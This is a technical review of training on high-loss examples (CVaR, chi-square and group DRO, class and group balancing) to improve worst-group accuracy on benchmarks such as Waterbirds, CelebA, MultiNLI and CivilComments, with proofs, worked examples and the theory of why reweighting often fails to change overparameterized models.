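# Training on the Worst Losses: The Record on Rare Subgroups and What It Implies for Rare Dangerous Behavior in AI Models

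## Average loss, tail loss and the worst-served group

Training adjusts a machine-learning classifier's parameters to minimize its average error on labeled examples. A model can have a low average error and still fail on a small fraction of cases, because they add little to the average. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that flags toxic online comments. In the training data, mentions of certain races or religions are correlated with toxicity, so the model learns to associate the two and wrongly flags harmless comments that mention them.

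Since about 2018, researchers have tried to fix this by training on the tail, meaning the examples with the highest loss. Labeling every training example by group is expensive, and sometimes nobody knows in advance which groups are at risk, but training computes each example's loss anyway. The approach is also appealing for AI safety, where the failure of interest may be a dangerous act that a model commits in a tiny fraction of its conversations.

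### Loss, classes and groups

Loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is on one example. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A loss of 0.05 then corresponds to a probability of about 95% on the right answer, a loss of 2.0 to about 14%, and a loss of 3.0 to 5%. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on training example $i$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $n$ for the number of examples. Average-loss training, which most papers call empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the parameters that minimize

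$$J_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta).$$

The average loss gives each of the $n$ examples the same weight, $1/n$, so cases that make up 1% of the data get 1% of the weight, however badly the model does on them.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, set out vocabulary that most of the literature shares. Each example has a class, which is the answer the model must predict, and one or more attributes, which are other properties of the example, such as the background of a photograph. A combination of class and attribute is a group. Bird photographs with two classes (waterbird, landbird) and two backgrounds (water, land) fall into four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

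$$\min_{g}\ \Pr[\,\text{the model is right}\mid\text{the example belongs to } g\,].$$

The worst-group figure depends on which groups people define before they measure, so a badly served set of cases that nobody thought to name does not show up in it.

In this literature the usual reason for a low worst-group accuracy is a spurious correlation: a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, make the idea exact with Bayes' rule. Suppose an input $x$ consists of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, such as the bird itself, and an attribute $a$, such as the background. Then

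$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The left-hand factor is the evidence from the bird, the middle factor is what the background adds to that evidence, and $P(y)$ is how common the class is. In the training data, a spurious correlation pushes the middle factor far above 1 for pairs that often occur together, such as waterbirds and water, and this raises the classifier's confidence. When the pairing no longer holds at test time, the extra confidence is misplaced.

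How fast a model learns each feature also matters. Idrissi and colleagues ran an artificial problem in which the spurious feature had four times the scale of the genuine one, so a model learned it much sooner. The problem also included 1,200 features of pure noise. A model trained on average loss used the spurious feature to separate most of each class and memorized the remaining examples through the noise. It did poorly on new minority cases because the memorized noise did not help classify them.

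### Four datasets

Nearly all of the experiments draw on the same four datasets, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses three of them.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by pasting birds from one photograph collection onto land or water backgrounds from another. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land, while in the test data each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. In CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the correlated attribute is gender. In the training data, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond.

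MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Because of an artifact of the crowdsourcing, 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions. CivilComments consists of online comments classified as toxic or non-toxic. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for models that face data unlike their training data, combines each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black, White) with each of the two classes to form 16 groups. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

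| Dataset | Training examples | Group counts | Smallest group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | landbirds on land 3,498; waterbirds on water 1,057; landbirds on water 184; waterbirds on land 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | women not blond 71,629; men not blond 66,874; blond women 22,880; blond men 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI (without / with negation) | 206,175 | entailment 67,376 / 1,521; neutral 66,630 / 1,992; contradiction 57,498 / 11,158 | 0.7% |
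| CivilComments, 16 groups | 148,304 | from 31,282 down to 1,003 | 0.7% |
| CivilComments, 4 groups (without / with any identity) | 269,038 | non-toxic 148,186 / 90,337; toxic 12,731 / 17,784 | 4.7% |

Two differences between the papers could confuse readers who check the table against them. Idrissi and colleagues mislabel the Waterbirds groups, describing the 56 images as landbirds on water and the 3,498 as waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, identify the 56 as waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues do too, and the counts in *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), taken from the dataset's metadata, agree with this. CivilComments has two versions, which *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists side by side. The four-group version exists because some training methods cannot handle overlapping groups. Its smallest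 group makes up about seven times as large a share of the data as the smallest group in the other version, and the two versions have different worst groups.

Average-loss training left wide gaps between average and worst-group accuracy on all four datasets. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 and BERT, standard image and language networks of the time. Accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group; on CelebA it was 94.8% and 41.1%, and on MultiNLI 82.5% and 65.7%. On CivilComments, the baseline in *WILDS* reached 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst of the 16 groups. The models are old, and the worst-group figures are uncertain. Liu and colleagues also trained on average loss, chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and got 72.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds, nearly 13 points above Sagawa's result.

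The worst-served group is not always the smallest. In MultiNLI, the smallest group is entailment pairs with a negation word, and the average-loss model of Liu and colleagues scored 80.4% on it. The same model scored only 67.9% on neutral pairs with a negation word, a group with about 470 more training examples. Accuracy on a group therefore depends on its difficulty and the direction of the spurious correlation as well as its rarity.

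Small test groups also add noise. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, so each photograph counts for more than half a percentage point of the group's accuracy. At an accuracy of 85%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so I would not read much into a gap of one or two points between methods on this group.

 

Methods also rank differently on different datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared methods' worst-group accuracies and found only a mild correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA. The correlation was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, an image benchmark with 60 classes, and the best method on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++.

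### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy is to set each example's weight from the size of its class or group before training starts. Class balancing gives every class the same total weight and then minimizes the weighted average loss. With $K$ classes and $n_c$ examples in class $c$, each example in that class gets weight $1/(K n_c)$. Group balancing does the same for groups, so with $m$ groups, each of the $n_g$ examples in group $g$ gets weight $1/(m\,n_g)$.

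Idrissi and colleagues describe two ways to balance classes or groups. Subsampling discards examples from the larger ones until all are the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps every example but draws from the smaller ones more often, so that each training batch is balanced on average. Subsampling to balance the groups in Waterbirds keeps only 224 of the 4,795 training images.

Class balancing raises the weight of a rare group much less than group balancing does. Waterbirds on land hold 1.2% of the weight under average loss, 2.5% under class balancing and 25% under group balancing. Class balancing raises the weight of all waterbirds, and 95% of those are still over water, so the link between bird and background remains. In the formula of Yang and colleagues, it evens out $P(y)$ and leaves the middle factor unchanged. On CelebA it raises the weight of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. On MultiNLI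 it changes almost nothing, since the three classes are already nearly the same size. Class balancing is easier to apply because class labels come with the task, while group balancing requires somebody to record the attribute of every training example.

### Weighting the tail

A tail objective takes its weights from the losses themselves, and the weights shift as the model learns. The standard example is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which comes from the study of financial risk. For a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 it is

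$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i q_i=1,\ \ q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

The maximum is over all weightings in which no example weighs more than $1/(\alpha n)$. The sum is largest when the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses each get this full weight, which brings the total to 1 (assuming $\alpha n$ is a whole number). CVaR is therefore the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. At $\alpha=1$ the cap is $1/n$, so all the weights must be equal and CVaR is the ordinary average. At $\alpha=1/n$ it is the single largest loss.

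An equivalent form, which *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) credits to Rockafellar and Uryasev, is more convenient for optimization:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i(\theta)-\eta,\,0)\Big\}.$$

The best threshold $\eta$ is the loss at the edge of the tail. Examples below it contribute nothing, so a training step ignores them.

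Neither formula refers to groups. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$. Minimizing CVaR could help unlabeled groups because CVaR is never lower than the worst group's loss, provided that $\alpha$ is no larger than that group's share of the data. *DORO* (2021) also proves this inequality.

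Group DRO is the counterpart for people who do have group labels. It minimizes the mean loss of whichever group is currently worst off:

$$J_{\text{group}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta).$$

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the loss under the least favorable reweighting of the data within some limit. CVaR limits the weight of each example. Group DRO, as Sagawa and colleagues define it, allows any mixture of whole groups, with equal weights for the examples within each group. The least favorable mixture puts all the weight on the group with the highest average loss, so group DRO minimizes that group's loss.

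### A thousand cases

An invented example shows how much these objectives can differ. Of 1,000 training cases, 10 belong to a minority group and have a loss of 2.0 each. The other 990 belong to the majority. Of these, 970 have a loss of 0.05 each, and the remaining 20, which might be blurred or mislabeled photographs, have a loss of 3.0 each.

The average loss is $(10\times 2.0+20\times 3.0+970\times 0.05)/1000=0.1285$, which looks fine. The majority's mean loss is about 0.11 because its 970 easy cases far outnumber its 20 hard ones. The minority's mean loss is 2.0, so the worst-group loss is 2.0. CVaR at 1% is the mean of the 10 highest losses, which all come from the hard majority cases, so it is 3.0.

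| Objective | Value | Weight on the 10 minority cases | Weight on the 20 hard majority cases | Weight on the 970 easy majority cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.1285 | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| CVaR at 1% | 3.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CVaR at 3% | 2.67 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Group balancing | 1.05 | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Group DRO | 2.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A careful practitioner would choose 1%, since it matches the minority's share exactly. The inequality holds, as 3.0 is above 2.0, but the minority gets no weight, which is less than it had under plain averaging. The tail and the neglected group are different sets of cases here, and CVaR cannot distinguish them because it uses only the loss.

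These losses are from one moment in training. If further steps bring the 20 hard cases below 2.0, the minority cases become the tail and receive the weight. That depends on what makes the hard cases hard. A model can perhaps learn to read a blurred photograph, but it can fit a wrong label only by memorizing it. The result also depends on the number of hard majority cases. With 5 instead of 20, minority cases would have made up half of the 1% tail from the start.

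The table omits class balancing because its effect depends on the size of the class the minority cases belong to. If the 10 minority cases belong to a class of 50 among the 1,000, with one other class, balancing raises their share of the weight from 1% to 10%. If the two classes are the same size, it does nothing for them. Like CVaR, class balancing needs no group labels on the training data, and it adds no tail fraction to tune. In several comparisons it has performed about as well as the tail methods. A tail method's worst-group accuracy therefore means little without a balanced baseline for comparison, and the question for the whole record is whether training on the tail helps rare cases more than balancing the data does.

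## What the proofs promise and what they rule out

The theoretical case for tail training rests on an upper bound on each group's loss. Measuring loss on a group is equivalent to reweighting the data so that cases in the group get extra weight and the others get none. If a model's loss stays low under every reweighting within some limit, it is therefore low on every group that is not too small, whether or not anybody has labeled the groups. Other theoretical work counts against the method, because many models can fit every training example, and for such models the weights often have no effect on the final model.

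### A bound that needs no group labels

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) aimed to protect minority users of a service whose operators don't know who those users are. The paper models the data distribution $P$ as a mixture of $K$ groups, where group $k$ has distribution $P_k$ and makes up a share $\alpha_k$ of the whole. The operators know neither the groups nor the shares. The goal is to keep the highest group loss low, where group $k$ has loss $R_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\ell(\theta)]$.

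Since they cannot measure $R_k$, they look at every distribution $Q$ that lies close enough to $P$. Let $w=Q/P$ be the weight that $Q$ gives to a case relative to $P$, so that the mean of $w$ under $P$ is 1. The chi-square divergence measures how uneven these weights are:

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big].$$

It is zero when $Q=P$. The chi-square ball of radius $r$ is the set of all $Q$ with divergence at most $r$, and the robust loss is the worst loss over that ball:

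$$R_{\text{dro}}(\theta;r)=\max_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)].$$

Their Proposition 2 is that $R_k(\theta)\le R_{\text{dro}}(\theta;r_k)$ for $r_k=(1/\alpha_k-1)^2$. The proof only has to show that $P_k$ lies inside the ball:

1. $P$ contains $\alpha_k P_k$ as one of its parts, so no case can be more than $1/\alpha_k$ times as likely under $P_k$ as under $P$. The weight $w=P_k/P$ therefore lies between 0 and $1/\alpha_k$.
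2. It follows that $w-1$ lies between $-1$ and $1/\alpha_k-1$. If the group is no more than half the data, the upper end is the larger in size, so $(w-1)^2$ never exceeds $(1/\alpha_k-1)^2$, and neither does its mean.
3. The group's distribution is then one of the candidates in the maximum, and the maximum is at least as large as the group's loss.

A developer needs to supply only a lower limit $\alpha_{\min}$ on the smallest group's share. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove a guarantee over time, for a service whose users leave at a rate that rises with their loss. If the robust loss stays below a certain level in every round, no group's share falls below $\alpha_{\min}$.

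### How large the ball has to be

For a group that makes up 1% of the data, the radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ is $99^2=9{,}801$. Step 2 above is wasteful, because it replaces the average of $(w-1)^2$ by its largest possible value. A shorter argument, which is not in the paper, gives a much smaller radius:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]-1=\mathbb{E}_{P_k}[w]-1\le \frac{1}{\alpha_k}-1.$$

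The first equality holds because $w$ has mean 1 under $P$. The second holds because weighting cases by $w$ turns an average under $P$ into an average under $P_k$. The last step uses $w\le 1/\alpha_k$ again. So a radius of $1/\alpha-1$ is enough to contain $P_k$. At $\alpha=1\%$ that radius is 99. If the groups do not overlap, no smaller radius is enough.

The argument works for a group of any size. The new radius is smaller than the published one for a group under half the data and larger for a group over half, where the published proposition can fail. For example, if a group with 80% of the data has a loss of 1 on every case and everyone else has a loss of 0, the published radius is 0.0625 and the robust loss is 0.9, below the group's true loss of 1. The error does no harm in practice because a developer chooses the radius for the smallest group, which is never over half the data when there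 are two or more groups.

The radius matters because a ball of radius $r$ includes a distribution that spreads all its weight evenly over a fraction $1/(1+r)$ of the data. That fraction is the intended 1% at $r=99$, but about one case in 9,800 at $r=9{,}801$. In Waterbirds, the smallest group is 56 of 4,795 training images, and the printed formula gives a radius of about 7,160. Putting all the weight on one image gives a divergence of only 4,794, so the ball contains every possible reweighting of the training set and the robust loss is the largest loss on any single image. With the smaller radius of 84.6, the ball extends just far enough to include an even weighting of those 56 images.

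### The threshold form

To train on the robust loss, one would rather not search over distributions. For any number $\eta$ and any $Q$ in the ball,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\eta+\mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-\eta)]\ \le\ \eta+\mathbb{E}_P[w\,(\ell-\eta)_+]\ \le\ \eta+\sqrt{1+r}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the excess of the loss over $\eta$, or zero if there is no excess. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality together with $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\le 1+r$. Minimizing the right-hand side over $\eta$ gives the robust loss exactly, a result that Hashimoto and colleagues credit to Duchi and Namkoong:

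$$R_{\text{dro}}(\theta;r)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+r}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}\Big\}.$$

They print a different constant in front, $\sqrt{2(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2+1}$. It fits a chi-square divergence with an extra factor of one half, which their definition doesn't have. The mistake makes the constant larger than necessary, so the bound still holds but is looser. With the radius $1/\alpha-1$, the constant is $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or 10 for a 1% group.

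Cases with a loss below $\eta$ drop out of training altogether. Above it, a case's weight grows in proportion to its excess loss, whereas CVaR gives every case in the tail the same weight. CVaR's cap $w\le 1/\alpha$ implies $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\le 1/\alpha$, so every weighting that CVaR allows also lies inside the chi-square ball of radius $1/\alpha-1$. For any group with a share of at least $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is at most one half,

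$$R_k\ \le\ \text{CVaR}_\alpha\ \le\ R_{\text{dro}}\big(1/\alpha-1\big)\ \le\ R_{\text{dro}}\big((1/\alpha-1)^2\big).$$

CVaR is therefore the closest of the three bounds to the group's actual loss. Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-square ball because it is easy to optimize and did better in their experiments than other balls of the same family. In practice they minimize the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$ for a fixed $\eta$, which they tune, so the radius does not have to appear in the code.

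### When the bound is loose

An upper bound on the worst group's loss is useful if it is close to that loss, which happens when losses differ between groups but hardly vary within them. In a simplified version of an example in Hashimoto and colleagues, nine tenths of the users sit at $-1$ and one tenth sit at $+1$. The model must choose a single point $\theta$, and each user's loss is their distance from it. Average-loss training picks $-1$ and leaves the minority with a loss of 2. The robust loss with radius 9 equals the loss of the worse-off group at every $\theta$, and minimizing it gives $\theta=0$, where both groups have a loss of 1.

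The bound is loose when a group that does well on average has its own tail of hard cases about as large as the minority group. This happens in the previous section's thousand invented cases, where the robust loss with a radius of 99 puts all its weight on the 20 hard majority cases, as CVaR at 1% did. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the same failure. They add that label noise makes it worse and that an adversary could plant high-loss examples that look like a neglected group. They call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions.

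Classification adds a difficulty of its own. What people care about in the end is the error rate, which corresponds to the 0–1 loss: 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Within the wrong answers there is nothing to rank. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that for a classifier with error rate $e$ that always gives the same answer to the same input,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\{1,\ e/\alpha\}.$$

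When each case is scored only as right or wrong, CVaR at level $\alpha$, the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, depends on the number of errors and not on which group they fall in. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the data. Classifier A is wrong on 4% of all cases, all in the minority, so it fails on 40% of the minority. Classifier B is wrong on 5% of every group. CVaR at 10% is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so minimizing it selects A, even though A fails on the minority eight times as often as B.

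Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved the result for chi-square and the other divergences of its family. Under the 0–1 loss, the worst-case error increases with the ordinary error until it reaches its maximum of 1, after which it cannot distinguish classifiers. With a chi-square ball of radius 99, this happens once the ordinary error is 1%, and at the printed radius of 9,801, once it is about 0.01%. One consequence they draw is that a developer who picks the regularization strength by worst-case error will in effect pick it by ordinary average error.

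The 0–1 loss has no useful gradient, so nobody trains on it directly, and the result does not settle what tail training on cross-entropy does. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems. If the model can represent any function and learns from the true distribution, robust training with a standard loss has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the unshifted training distribution. For real models and finite data, with two classes, any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of average-loss training with a steeper loss function, which reacts more strongly to large errors. The threshold form shows this directly, since for a fixed $\eta$ Hashimoto and colleagues minimize the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$. A steeper loss can give a different model than the standard loss, but it gives more weight to outliers in general, so neglected groups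 benefit only if they are among them.

Hu and colleagues need one more condition to conclude that training with the steeper loss still aims for the best classifier for the training distribution. An example on the decision boundary must still receive some weight, which they consider a mild requirement. Under the logistic loss, such an example has a loss of about 0.69. That is below the $\eta=0.95$ that Hashimoto and colleagues used with this loss in a simulated task, so the example gets no weight and this part of the argument does not apply to their setting.

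Hu and colleagues tested linear models on eight datasets, measuring worst-case error when only the class proportions can change. Robust training over individual examples did worse than average-loss training on five datasets, better on two and equally well on one, though several of the gaps were small. They attribute this to the reweighting being free to pick out any set of high-loss examples. Their remedy gives all the examples in a user-specified group the same weight. With the classes as groups, worst-case error on a letter-recognition dataset fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. This method is close to group DRO, and it again requires the labels that the chi-square bound seemed to make unnecessary.

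*Boosted CVaR Classification* gives a way to avoid the 0–1 result without group information. A model that picks its answer at random from several classifiers can have an expected loss between 0 and 1 on each case. Suppose five classifiers are each 90% accurate and at least four of them are right on every case. Any one of them alone has a 10% CVaR of 1, while the random mixture has a 10% CVaR of 0.2 and the same average accuracy. The paper trains such mixtures by boosting, which adds classifiers one at a time and puts extra weight on the cases where earlier ones failed. It reports better tail performance than single classifiers on four datasets. At equal accuracy, the mixture makes as many mistakes as a single classifier, but they don't fall on the same cases every time. This helps a user whom a single classifier would always fail, but it is worth much less when one failure is enough to cause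 the harm.

### Reweighting and the model that training ends with

The results so far concern the value of the objective. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study what training produces when a model is large enough to fit all its training data. They define generalized reweighting as any procedure that, at each step $t$, gives each example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a gradient step on the weighted average loss. The weights may be fixed, as in class or group balancing, or change with the losses, as in CVaR and group DRO. Average-loss training is the case with equal weights.

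Their simplest theorem is about a linear model $f(x)=\langle\theta,x\rangle$ with the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$, and inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that are linearly independent, so none is a combination of the others. This requires at least as many parameters as examples. If the training loss goes to zero, the final parameters depend only on the starting point and the training examples. The weights have no influence on them. The argument has four steps:

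1. One training step changes the parameters by $-\gamma\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\big(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The change is a combination of the inputs, and the weights affect only the coefficients.
2. Adding up all the steps, $\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}$ is always a combination of the inputs, whatever the weights were along the way.
3. Because the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of them, added to $\theta^{(0)}$, fits every label. There are $n$ coefficients to find and $n$ independent equations that fix them.
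4. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters must approach that one solution.

Two examples in three dimensions show how this works. Let $x_1=(1,0,1)$ with label $1$ and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with label $-1$, and start from $\theta=(0,0,0)$. Any combination $a x_1+b x_2$ equals $(a,\,b,\,a+b)$. Fitting the first label requires $2a+b=1$ and fitting the second requires $a+2b=-1$, so $a=1$ and $b=-1$, and the parameters are $(1,-1,0)$. Many other parameter vectors, such as $(0,-2,1)$, also fit both labels, but gradient steps from zero cannot reach them. The table shows training with a learning rate of 0.5.

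| Steps | Equal weights | Weight 0.9 on the first example, 0.1 on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, −0.25, 0) | (0.45, −0.05, 0.40) |
| 10 | (0.94, −0.94, 0) | (0.74, −0.52, 0.22) |
| 50 | (1.00, −1.00, 0) | (0.99, −0.98, 0.01) |
| 100 | (1.00, −1.00, 0) | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) |

On a new input $(0,0,1)$, the two models predict 0 and 0.40 after one step, but after a hundred steps they agree. The weights changed the path and speed of training but not the solution it reached.

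Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six MNIST images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They trained it three times, using average loss, fixed balancing weights and group DRO. All three runs drove the training loss to zero and converged to the same parameters. This confirms the algebra in a small case, but it doesn't show how often real training reaches this regime.

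### Wide networks, regularization and classification

The argument for linear models carries over to very wide neural networks. The wider a fully connected network is, the less its parameters need to move to fit the data, and the more it behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients at the start of training. Zhai and colleagues prove that this approximation holds throughout reweighted training. Under the squared loss, at any test point of length at most 1, the gap between the outputs of the reweighted network and those of a network trained on the average loss shrinks at least as fast as $\tilde d^{-1/4}$, where $\tilde d$ is the width. They found errors in an earlier proof they were extending, so they had to set the last layer's weights to zero at the start of training.

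Regularization breaks the equivalence in principle. If training also penalizes the distance $\|\theta-\theta^{(0)}\|^2$, the model trades off fit against the penalty, and the example weights influence which examples it fits less well. But this matters only if the regularized model fits the training data noticeably worse. If its average training loss still ends below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularized average-loss training by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, in the limit of large width. On the six images, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the training loss still went to zero and the three methods reached the same parameters. With a coefficient of 10, the loss stayed above zero and the methods reached different parameters. The theorem is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' earlier results on group DRO, where strong regularization kept worst-group accuracy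 up but lowered training accuracy.

The mathematics changes with cross-entropy, or its two-class form the logistic loss, because even a confident correct answer has a loss above zero. The parameters of a model that fits the data therefore grow forever, and only their direction can converge. For linear models, Soudry and colleagues showed in 2017 that the direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training examples as far from the boundary as possible. Zhai and colleagues extend this to reweighted training, showing that the limit is the same if every example's weight stays above some fixed positive value, the training error goes to zero and the direction converges.

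A rough calculation shows why. For a correct answer with a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $q$ gives $e^{-(m-\ln q)}$. A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering that example's margin by $\ln 256\approx 5.5$. If margins keep growing, this fixed reduction eventually becomes negligible, but because they grow roughly like the logarithm of the number of training steps, that can take a very large number of steps.

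Zhai and colleagues prove a result for wide neural networks trained under the logistic loss with regularization. If the training loss is small enough, the network gives the same answer as the max-margin classifier of its linear approximation wherever that classifier is confident. They have no result without regularization, because the linear approximation fails when the parameters grow without limit.

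### Where the assumptions fail

The equivalence depends on the model fitting every training example. A model that cannot do so must make errors somewhere, and the example weights determine where. Suppose a labeling mistake adds a third example to the two above, with the same input $(1,0,1)$ but the label $-1$. No parameters fit both labels, and the prediction on that input now converges to the weighted average of 1 and $-1$. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies a common case, last-layer retraining, in which a developer freezes a trained network and refits only its final layer. That layer has too few parameters to fit every example, so the choice of weights matters.

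Stopping training early has a similar effect, as the first rows of the table show. Zhai and colleagues concede that tail methods can beat average-loss training on easy tasks when training stops early, but they say the advantage mostly disappears in realistic benchmarks even then. That claim rests on their experiments, not on the theorem. They also note that real networks may not behave like the very wide ones they analyze.

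The proof by Zhai and colleagues that the training loss reaches zero assumes a sufficiently small learning rate and that each example's weight converges to a positive limit. Fixed balancing weights meet the condition on weights automatically. Group DRO plausibly does too, because its update multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, so the weights stop changing once the losses vanish. Zhai and colleagues saw the weights settle this way on the six images.

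CVaR does not meet the condition that all weights approach positive limits, because at every step it gives exactly zero weight to most of the data. The theorem for linear models under squared loss still applies whenever CVaR drives the loss to zero, as it does in the two-example problem. There, CVaR at 50% puts all the weight on whichever example currently has the higher loss, and with the same learning rate it reaches $(0.97,-0.98,-0.02)$ after six steps, on its way to the same $(1,-1,0)$. For wide networks and for the logistic loss, the unregularized theorems require positive weights, so they do not cover exact CVaR or, in general, the thresholded chi-square objective. Zhai and colleagues describe their result as reaching "most DRO variants", which slightly overstates its scope for objectives that ignore part of the data.

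The max-margin limit comes from the exponential tail of the logistic loss. According to work that Zhai and colleagues cite, the weights affect the limit for linear classifiers if the loss falls off more slowly, for example as an inverse power of the margin. Zhai and colleagues suggest such a loss as one way forward, along with adjusting the margins per class and starting from a better pretrained model.

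### Importance weights in real networks

Experimental evidence came before the theory. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from the CIFAR-10 collection. They scaled down the loss on one class by a constant, with ratios between the classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256, and counted how many test images the network labeled as dogs. Early in training, the count shifted with the weights. After 1,000 passes through the data (epochs), it was indistinguishable from the count under unweighted training for most of the ratios.

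The models also agreed about individual images. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, versus 78% of networks that differed only in their random initialization. The comparison is not quite fair, because Byrd and Lipton took each weighted model's answer as a majority vote over nine random seeds, which removes noise. Still, any remaining effect of the weights must be small compared with the effect of the seed.

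The pattern held when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, which the network could still fit, and when they fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases. In a residual network, the weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs, but not when they removed batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations during training. An L2 penalty on the parameters also preserved some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalize large parameters, preserved none. Byrd and Lipton object that this is an odd way to control the effect of the weights, since it relies on an otherwise unrelated regularization setting. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), got consistent results.

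The reweighting theorems describe the end of a process that most developers cut short, so they don't settle how well tail training works in practice. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the most heavily weighted models in Byrd and Lipton's runs took more than 100 to settle. An ordinary fine-tuning run therefore ends while the weights still matter. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that the weights change the speed of convergence in linear models on separable data. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) argues more generally that the pull toward the max-margin classifier appears very late in training, exponentially slowly even for linear models, and that the exact limiting classifier has been worked out only in limited settings.

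### Why discarding examples can help

Subsampling and reweighting aim at the same balance, but they give different results for a model that fits every training example. In the two-example problem, a weight of 0.001 on the second example still leads to $(1,-1,0)$, though training takes a long time. A weight of exactly zero, which discards the example, leads to $(0.5,0,0.5)$, and that model predicts 0.5 for the discarded example, whose label was $-1$. Byrd and Lipton found the same difference in their networks. When they removed part of one class from the training set, the network assigned more images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the shift.

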